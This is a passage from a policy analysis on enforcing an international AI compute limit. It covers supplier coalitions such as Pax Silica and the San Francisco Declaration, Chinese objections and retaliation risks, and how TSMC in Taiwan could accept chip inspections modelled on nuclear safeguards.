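A chip group would need fewer governments than the NSG. Britain had to consider eleven other countries whose companies made, or might make, a single component it wanted to keep from Pakistan. The NSG's members feared that competitors would take the sales they refused, but the Dutch need not fear this with EUV machines because ASML has no rival. However, a government that refused to join would matter more in a chip group. Six other nuclear suppliers could have tightened their own exports without France, but no group could control EUV machines without the Netherlands.

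Nuclear and chip exports also differ in how long they stay useful. India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply about twenty years earlier. AI chips go out of date commercially within a few years, but a hidden cluster would become less dangerous with age only if an agreement also slowed research into algorithms. Lithography machines last much longer than chips, so they are more like reactors.

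Reactors also have different customers from chips. Governments and power companies buy them in small numbers, so two governments can exchange formal promises about each sale. They could not do that for millions of chips a quarter. But a few American companies buy most of the chips, and suppliers could demand detailed assurances from buyers of that size. Smaller orders could be covered by a general promise from the buyer's government. Resellers would remain the weak point, as they already are in the smuggling trade.

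Nuclear suppliers also faced commercial pressure, though they had far fewer sales to lose than chip companies do. In 1975 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling.

A company can train a model remotely on chips in another country, whereas uranium cannot be enriched remotely in this way. The NSG's rules on passing goods to third parties therefore do not address rented computing. The United States tried to address it in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia,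 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that report on their use. A chip group could attach similar conditions to its trigger list, requiring buyers to disclose both their chips and the customers who rent them.

The largest difference is that the NSG did not restrict American or Soviet weapons, whereas a compute limit would restrict the United States and China themselves. The NSG's history supports letting some suppliers join late when the aim is to stop chips spreading to other countries. It offers no precedent for one rival counting what a foreign factory delivers to the other, which Beijing would want to do at TSMC from the day the limit took effect.

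## Whether a supplier coalition without China helps or hinders a deal with China

Pax Silica, the closest thing to a suppliers' group for AI chips, has no Chinese member, whereas the Soviet Union was a founder of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, and by the following June about two dozen governments had joined or were about to. Nothing these governments have signed limits their own use of compute, and American companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, remain free to train models of any size. Pax Silica therefore can't replace a compute limit, but it could make one easier or harder to negotiate with China.

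### What the members signed first

Pax Silica's founding declaration is a non-binding statement of intent. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds that it created no new chip policy and mostly gave a common name to existing US arrangements, such as export controls aligned with the Netherlands and Japan and industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea. The members coordinate on chips, computing infrastructure, energy, logistics and critical minerals, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The range is wide because the chip supply chain has many chokepoints. Elcano counts more than 50 steps at which a single region has over 65% of the world market, and China holds some of them.

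Japan and South Korea were members of Pax Silica from the start. Taiwan had only guest status, along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. Elcano also lists the Netherlands as a founder, but two articles relay a Financial Times report that the Netherlands joined in June 2026: Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) and Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). The Dutch probably attended the founding meeting without signing.

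Germany joined in the same week as the Netherlands, and the European Commission signed for the EU as a whole on 25 June. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions better coordination with trusted partners and new business for European companies. France had called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe, and pointed out that Brussels had presented a plan to depend less on foreign technology just two weeks earlier. Supporters replied that Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone and could influence the rules better from inside. France had similar fears about the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975.

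Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were also due to join that week, which would bring the total to 24. Several of these countries have minerals, and Panama has its canal, but none makes advanced chips. Their membership may help the coalition find alternatives to Chinese minerals, but it will slow negotiations over a common list of chip controls if all 24 members have to agree on it.

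### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) list all ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), following the Financial Times, counts nine. A Korean report of the same story, 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, names nine, omitting Singapore, which probably explains the difference.

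Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days. On 11 November, EU governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate, but it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. There seems to be no report that any of the four has signed since. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China on 25 November, still counted ten signatories, including the United States.

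| Supplier state | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Member since December 2025 | Signed |
| South Korea | Member since December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | Joined in June 2026 | Expected to sign, no signature reported |
| Taiwan | Guest at the founding | Not a signatory |

All three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are thus based in countries that signed, but neither TSMC nor ASML is.

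The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 gives the fullest account of the declaration on AI supply chain security in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The declaration does not name China. Its signatories treat economic security as part of national security and promise to cooperate against economic coercion, supply disruptions and non-market practices. They also promise to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile actor a large military or intelligence advantage. "Sensitive technology" includes software, materials and know-how, and the components and equipment needed to produce them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms.

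Five working groups are to follow, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations by itself. Signing it did not change the legal powers of Japanese export officials. The declaration also has no common list of controlled goods, which could have been the most useful part for a compute limit.

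Some EU governments still found the text too strong. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they complained about vague definitions and a loss of control over their own regulation. 凤凰网 explains that they feared Washington would use broad terms to press them into new restrictions. They also remembered a framework from the last days of the Biden administration that would have given some EU countries better access to AI chips than others. Trump withdrew it before it took effect.

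Washington also wanted the declaration to use the term "super intelligence", on which the American and Chinese texts had differed in September. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood this to mean "artificial intelligence", the term in its own law. The final text includes such a footnote for some participants. Even close partners could not agree on one word for the technology, so a treaty with China that depends on exact thresholds will need much more drafting.

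Two American programmes could strengthen the coalition. One is a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In March the State Department announced that it intended to contribute $250 million, about 2% of ASML's quarterly sales, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the public money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

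The other programme, Silicon Highway, would check cargo in Panama by comparing manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and would use cryptography to verify shipments. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for a pilot there and possible expansion to other countries. Applications closed in August, and by mid-November no recipient was publicly known. A system like this could help inspectors follow AI chips from a factory to a declared data centre. But most known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia, so Singapore would be a better place to test that use.

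### What a united group could offer

China can punish a supplier most easily when that supplier acts alone, as Dutch officials feared. If Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany adopted the same controls on the same day, China would have to retaliate against all four or put up with the controls. It also could not buy from one what another had refused, so it would have more reason to bargain.

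So far, though, Pax Silica gives Washington little to bargain with, because the group imposes no restrictions that it could offer to lift. The controls that Beijing wants removed are in American, Dutch and Japanese law, and Washington can relax its own without asking the other members. The coalition would add leverage only if its members agreed to keep or relax their controls together. For example, they could jointly offer HBM in return for inspections at SMIC.

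Pax Silica may be more useful after a deal than before one. Its working group on technology security could draft control lists and compare refused licences, and its members could later apply the same lists to everyone outside a US–China agreement. The Western allies made a similar change when they replaced CoCom with Wassenaar, but Pax Silica would have to change faster and strengthen its controls rather than weaken them.

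Elcano expects Washington to use the coalition to stop a new ASML or TSMC from emerging outside its close partners. That would also make a compute limit easier to verify, because inspectors can monitor a few suppliers more easily than many. But Beijing would see the policy as a plan to keep China dependent.

### Beijing's objections

The day after the signing, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 凤凰网. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a market. In June, Ding Chun of Fudan University had warned in Tao's article that membership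 could expose Europe to American extraterritorial rules and pressure to buy American products.

These statements reject the coalition but not cooperation on AI. The foreign ministry called for joint work on governance in the same reply, and neither it nor the newspaper threatened to retaliate. The statements were also public and partly meant for hesitant Europeans, so they are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept in private.

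The Chinese complaint about containment has some basis. Elcano, which is not a Chinese institution, also describes the strategy as partly containment. It argues that the United States has stopped trying to halt China's progress and now sells it older chips while keeping the newest for itself and its partners. By its account, Washington once aimed for a lead of four to five years and now settles for six to eighteen months. No Chinese government would sign an agreement to stay behind permanently. A joint compute limit would be easier to accept because the United States would have to stop too, but Beijing would need to believe that Washington intended to comply.

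Pax Silica probably does little to speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. China was already building its own memory and lithography industries in response to the export controls, and the declaration creates no new shortage because it withholds no product. It could have a larger effect on other buyers. Elcano expects countries outside the coalition to buy Chinese hardware and adapt their systems to it. Huawei has few chips to spare today, but if its output grows, it could sell them in places where neither Washington nor TSMC has a record of them. An agreement would then need China's own export records, which a coalition without China cannot obtain.

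### Rare earths and the risk of retaliation

Chinese retaliation could do more damage. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%, according to Elcano. It has a near monopoly on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. Chipmaking machines, cars and weapons all contain these magnets, so a long interruption in Chinese exports would eventually reduce the supply of all three.

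China has used this kind of leverage before. In the summer of 2023, as Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines were coming into force, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule on rare earths. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The rule worked much like the American foreign direct product rule (FDPR), and China would have reviewed sales for making advanced chips case by case.

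A few weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended its new rule for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Pressure did bring the two governments to a bargain, but they only paused their latest measures and made no progress on AI. The supplier states, whose companies also needed the minerals, had no part in it.

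In both years China acted after other governments had introduced controls with legal force. It has so far only criticised the Pax Silica declarations. The Netherlands or Japan would be at risk if the coalition began to write binding restrictions, and its mineral projects would not protect them soon. Elcano expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade, even if the members build alternatives. The two countries would therefore be exposed to Chinese retaliation throughout the years when their leverage over China is greatest.

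If China signed a compute agreement, much of this risk would disappear, because Beijing would then want the suppliers to enforce the controls. This is a reason to settle the main terms with China before the coalition adopts new restrictions of its own. In the meantime, the members can prepare lists and reporting rules without provoking much more than complaints.

### The events of November 2026

The San Francisco Declaration came four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The United States also tightened its chip controls shortly before the meeting. Its November rule on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore. Singapore signed the declaration, so membership of the coalition did not exempt it from American controls.

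박 interprets the declaration's timing as a signal to Xi that Washington and its allies would resist Chinese control of the AI supply chain. That may be right, but the State Department organised the declaration, the Commerce Department wrote the chip rule, and the Treasury secretary spoke for the AI dialogue. Three departments working to their own timetables could have produced the same sequence without a common plan.

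The leaders met anyway, and both spoke of cooperating on AI. Beijing was evidently willing to talk despite the coalition and the new rule. However, Xi was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and would have faced serious consequences for turning Trump away. A meeting that either side could easily have cancelled would have been a better test of Beijing's willingness to talk.

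The sequence also does not show that the declaration helped. Neither government is known to have proposed a compute limit in Shenzhen, so Beijing never had to decide whether the coalition made such a limit more or less attractive. China had not obviously retaliated by early December, but this is weak evidence, because its gallium and germanium controls took effect about ten months after the American rules of October 2022.

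Beijing's demands in a negotiation about chips would help show whether the coalition helps or hinders a deal. If Beijing offered access to SMIC in return for South Korean memory, the suppliers' unity would be helping. If it refused to discuss inspections until Washington dissolved Pax Silica, the coalition would be an obstacle. Neither had happened in public as of early December 2026.

### What would have to change

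Pax Silica would need a different purpose before it could help enforce a joint limit.

| | Pax Silica in December 2026 | Under a joint compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own compute | No limit | Caps on training and declared chips |
| Target | China, though unnamed | Anyone outside the agreement |
| Controlled goods | Broad definitions, no common list | An exact list of chips, memory and machines |
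| Tracking | A proposed cargo pilot in Panama | Records of each AI chip from the factory onward |
| China's role | None | Inspections, export reports and a share in decisions |

Limits on the members' own compute would be the hardest to win. One of the five working groups is about policies that encourage innovation, and 凤凰网 reports that Washington hopes to use Pax Silica to move Europe towards lighter regulation of AI. Some members joined to get closer to the technology. The United Arab Emirates loosened its ties with China and, in Elcano's account, received a place among Washington's partners in return. It would have reason to resent a cap soon afterwards. The United States would have to accept the limit itself before asking the others to follow.

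An exact control list would be easier to agree on, because several European governments already want clearer criteria. They could support a list that applied to every country outside the agreement, since the EU's dual-use list already covers exports to all countries outside the EU. Beijing would object less to such a list than to one written for China, particularly if it also restricted American partners that stayed out of the agreement.

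China would not have to join Pax Silica. The coalition exists partly to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals, and as a member China would have strong reason to obstruct that work. The current members could keep Pax Silica for minerals and investment and form a separate chip group with China to enforce the limit. Japanese and South Korean officials could serve in both groups and use the same technical lists.

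The new group would also need TSMC's cooperation, and Taiwan's guest seat in Pax Silica has not secured it. Making Taiwan a full member might please Washington, but Beijing would probably treat the move as a sovereignty dispute and become less willing to discuss chips.

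## How Taiwan could take part

Inspectors most need access to factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors. But the Chinese government claims Taiwan as part of China and opposes any arrangement that treats it as a state. Taiwan's government has reason to fear that Washington and Beijing will write rules for its largest industry without it. No government seems to have said publicly whether it would accept international inspections at TSMC, so the best guide to their positions is how each has handled Taiwan's place in other organisations.

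Beijing relies on UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, which in 1971 gave China's UN seat to the People's Republic and removed the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Taipei Times (2025) reports on a Chinese document accusing the United States of distorting the resolution to win Taiwan "international space". Washington complains that Beijing misuses the resolution to shut Taiwan out.

Taiwan can lose its access to international bodies when that access depends on Beijing, as happened at the World Health Assembly. Taiwan attended as an observer from 2009 to 2016 under President Ma Ying-jeou, who had signed trade agreements with China. Beijing has kept it out since 2017 because Ma's successor, Tsai Ing-wen, would not accept that both sides belong to "one China", according to Devdiscourse's *China says it won't allow Taiwan to attend WHO's annual assembly*. In May 2026 the Chinese Ministry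 of Foreign Affairs repeated that Taiwan has no right to attend without the central government's approval. An inspection agreement that required Beijing's approval could lapse whenever Taiwanese voters chose a government that Beijing disliked.

Taipei has its own worries about the US–China talks. Taipei Times (2026) reports that after the May summit, Taiwan's foreign ministry welcomed an American assurance that policy on Taiwan had not changed. In November Trump and Xi discussed Taiwan and AI at the same meeting, so Taipei may fear that one will be traded for the other. In March, an editorial in Taipei Times (2026) complained that Taiwan is always a "rules taker", while Japan had an expert on the UN's AI panel.

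### How nuclear inspections survived

Nuclear inspections in Taiwan began as a condition of supply. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States provided Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material and could check that Taiwan used them peacefully. The IAEA took over the checks in 1964. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after Taiwan lost its UN seat, the two governments and the agency signed the agreement that still governs the inspections.

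The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the procedure. The agency keeps an inventory of what the United States has supplied to Taiwan, the plutonium and similar material that Taiwan produces with it, and every facility that contains any of it. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own inspection rights over it. If the agency can't do its job, the item comes off the inventory and the United States regains those rights.

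Taiwan has since agreed to treat all its nuclear material and equipment as American, wherever it came from, which put all of it under inspection. The White House told Congress in 2014 that this also let countries such as Canada and France supply Taiwan without inspection agreements of their own.

Taiwan's loss of its UN seat could have ended the inspections. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but Beijing called the ratification illegal. In April 1972 Aninoiu, a Romanian diplomat in Vienna, reported that the IAEA, under pressure from Washington, was preparing an inspection by an American (*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, 1972). According to the cable, the agency's head wanted to discuss the inspection in Beijing, and the agency was willing to carry it out discreetly while telling the Chinese government all the details.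 The cable is second-hand and predates the planned inspection, but the compromise it describes could also work for chips, by giving Beijing information about the factories without requiring it to recognise Taiwan's government.

In 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept the 1971 agreement in force and applied American laws about foreign nations to Taiwan. Since then Washington and Taipei have signed agreements through two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). Their nuclear agreement of December 2013 uses the name "Government of the Republic of China" where it cites the agreements of 1971 and 1972, but its own terms refer to "the authorities represented by TECRO". It took effect on 22 June 2014, according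 to *Taiwan-U.S.* by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

The IAEA kept inspecting in Taiwan after China joined the agency in 1984. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission notes in *IAEA* that Taiwan accepted the measures in the agency's stricter additional protocol in 1998, sooner than most member states. It did so through an exchange of letters that took three months.

Taiwan tried to develop nuclear weapons despite inspections. *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (Kassenova, 2011) gives American pressure much of the credit for Taiwan's decision to stop. The United States had a lot of leverage because American factories made all the fuel for Taiwan's reactors.

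### Trade membership and copied lists

Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own foreign trade, so Taiwan could join without anyone deciding whether it is a state. It applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990 and entered on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China. The wait was long partly because the existing members had agreed that China should enter first.

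An AI agreement could also admit customs territories. Beijing would probably resist this in a treaty that provides for inspections and military action, which are normally matters for states. It would suit a supplier group better, because the group would mostly deal with exports. Even if Taiwan joined such a group, Beijing could still dispute the terms of its participation. Taiwan belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as an "economy", yet a year before the Shenzhen summit Beijing suggested that participants would have to accept its one-China principle. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Washington insisted on Taiwan's "full and equal participation".

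Taiwan cannot join the four export control regimes, but it copies their lists into its own law. Kassenova found that Taiwan also requires licences for unlisted goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction or missiles. In a letter accompanying the 2013 nuclear agreement, TECRO promised that Taiwan's nuclear trade would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. According to CSIS, Taiwan is the only American ally with even a partial equivalent of Washington's countrywide controls on advanced chips for China.

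Taiwan could therefore adopt a compute agreement's control list on the first day, but it would need more help from others to enforce it. Because Taiwan is outside the regimes, it does not receive their notices of refused licences or take part in their discussions of suspicious buyers. In 2011 Kassenova also found weak controls on goods passing through Taiwan's ports and on technology sent electronically. After a Taiwanese company made 14 illegal shipments to North Korea, those responsible received only suspended sentences. A chip group that excluded Taiwan from its warnings would repeat the regimes' mistake with the most important supplier.

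### Copying the nuclear model

Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan adhere to their agreement in the same way it adheres to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and would accept routine inspections, short-notice inspections, or both. Scher and colleagues leave the terms to negotiators.

The original legal basis does not fully apply to AI chips. Washington could hand inspection rights to the IAEA because it had acquired them as Taiwan's supplier, but Taiwan is the supplier of AI chips. TSMC does depend on American machines and design software, so Washington could ask Taiwan to accept inspections as a condition of further supply, then transfer that right to the agreement's technical body. A clause treating all of TSMC's equipment as American would also cover its Dutch and Japanese machines. This would require Taipei's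 consent, and a threat to cut off TSMC would not be very credible because American companies would lose the chips it makes for them.

Beijing has more to gain from chip inspections than from nuclear ones. The IAEA assures it that Taiwan is not building a bomb, and inspectors at TSMC would tell it how many chips American companies were receiving. This gives Beijing a practical reason to tolerate vague wording about Taiwan's status. Beijing might still demand to authorise the inspections, as it does with Taiwan's attendance at the World Health Assembly, and Taipei would almost certainly refuse. Each side could instead issue its own statement that the arrangement leaves its position unchanged, much as Washington and Beijing published separate texts in September.

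### Who would enter TSMC

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body coordinates monitoring at chip factories. The draft does not specify the inspectors' nationality, so they need not be Chinese. But a university in Taipei, like one anywhere else, would need a Chinese official's approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP. Taiwan could ask for inspectors from countries other than China or give up runs of that size.

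Under the 2013 nuclear agreement, the United States could send its own inspectors if the IAEA ever stopped inspecting, provided they were acceptable to TECRO. TECRO could not refuse them unreasonably, and Taiwanese staff could accompany them. The MIRI draft similarly requires both the inspected member and the member that requested a short-notice inspection to approve the team. As a non-member, Taiwan would have this right only if a side agreement granted it. Taiwan could then reject Chinese nationals and Beijing could reject Americans, leaving inspectors from countries that both accept.

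Pressing Taipei to admit Chinese officials would also be awkward for Washington. In 1982 the United States gave Taiwan six assurances, including that it would not pressure Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Chinese engineers could check much of the system without entering the factory. They could examine the cameras and seals before inspectors installed them, and compare the factory's totals with the number of chips that inspectors found in American data centres. It is uncertain whether Beijing would accept this, because it would have to trust people it had approved but did not employ.

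### What Beijing would learn

Keeping Chinese inspectors out would not by itself protect TSMC's secrets, because the draft requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives, unfiltered. Other provisions require the body to protect commercial secrets, and require inspectors on short-notice visits to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Scher and colleagues do not explain how to reconcile these rules. Taiwan's safest option is to limit what the technical body receives.

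Even simple counts can reveal valuable information. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 AI processors and inspectors report that 1,000 wafers produced 42,000 working ones. The yield is then

42,000 ÷ (1,000 × 60) = 70%.

TSMC would not want SMIC to know this figure or see it improve from month to month. Inspectors need to see the failed processors so that nobody can hide good ones among them, but the inspectors could watch them being destroyed on site and report only the finished chips. Camera recordings could stay in the factory under a double seal, which inspectors and Taiwanese officials would open together if the totals didn't match.

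Beijing would still learn how many chips each American buyer received. Nvidia and Google would dislike that, but that is largely what the inspections are for. The United States would get the same kind of information about Chinese companies from inspectors at SMIC.

### Machines and military force

Taiwan's chip industry would suffer more from being outside the treaty than its nuclear power industry has from similar exclusion. Under the MIRI draft's export rules, TSMC could lose access to ASML's machines. But if Taiwan were treated as a member, Beijing could use its seat on the Executive Council to veto every new machine for TSMC. A side agreement would have to include advance approval for spare parts and replacements, and perhaps for a fixed amount of expansion.

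Taiwan would also need protection from Article XII. It allows any member, as a last resort, to use force against a country that is building superintelligence in breach of the rules, including those on chip production. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. The draft forbids permanent occupation and annexation, but Beijing could argue that taking Taiwan would not be annexation because the island already belongs to China. The Council is supposed to review each use of force, but it decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself.

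Taipei could hardly accept inspections under an agreement that gave Beijing a new legal argument for attacking it. The simplest remedy is a clause in the US–China text that rules out any use of force against Taiwan under the agreement. Beijing would object to that wording because it has never renounced force against the island. A neutral version might protect every site under continuous inspection, which would cover SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's.

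The Council can invite only members of the agreement to its debates, so Taiwan would need an exception to be heard on rules about its own factories. Pax Silica is a modest precedent. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), Taiwan takes part in it without having signed, and it sent a deputy minister to the June summit.

### Before or alongside a US–China deal

Washington and Taipei could settle most of these terms before the United States and China sign anything. The nuclear arrangement began with American inspections under a bilateral agreement, and the IAEA took over later. An AIT–TECRO agreement on chips could likewise start with American inspectors and provide for the technical body to take over once it exists.

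| Stage | Washington and Taipei | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | AIT and TECRO sign inspection terms; American inspectors test the count at TSMC | Negotiators agree what each side needs to see |
| When the limit takes effect | Taiwan and the technical body exchange letters; its inspectors take over | The Council approves the budget and inspection procedures |

The nuclear record suggests that this could be done within a year. The 2013 agreement took effect six months after it was signed, and the 1998 letters took three months. Inspecting TSMC would be more intrusive than either step, because Taiwan already had decades of experience with nuclear inspectors, so the first chip agreement would probably take longer to negotiate.

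Waiting until after the deal would be expensive. If American designers receive 3.5 million H100-equivalents a month, a three-month exchange of letters that began only when the limit took effect would let

3 × 3.5 million = 10.5 million H100-equivalents

leave the factories without an independent count. That is about half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

Beijing might see an early agreement as an upgrade in relations between Washington and Taipei. The two governments could reduce that risk by presenting the agreement as a technical extension of existing export controls and telling Beijing beforehand, as the IAEA planned to do in 1972. Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than a Taiwanese signature on the main treaty. Taipei would also have its protections in writing before Washington was under pressure to close a deal with China.

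The side agreement would need a stricter exit clause than the nuclear agreement, which any of its three signatories can end with six months' notice. If Taiwan or the United States withdrew, TSMC could keep making chips without inspections. Taiwan could accept the MIRI draft's rule that unmonitored factories stop making AI chips, provided that production could continue if Beijing had obstructed the inspections.
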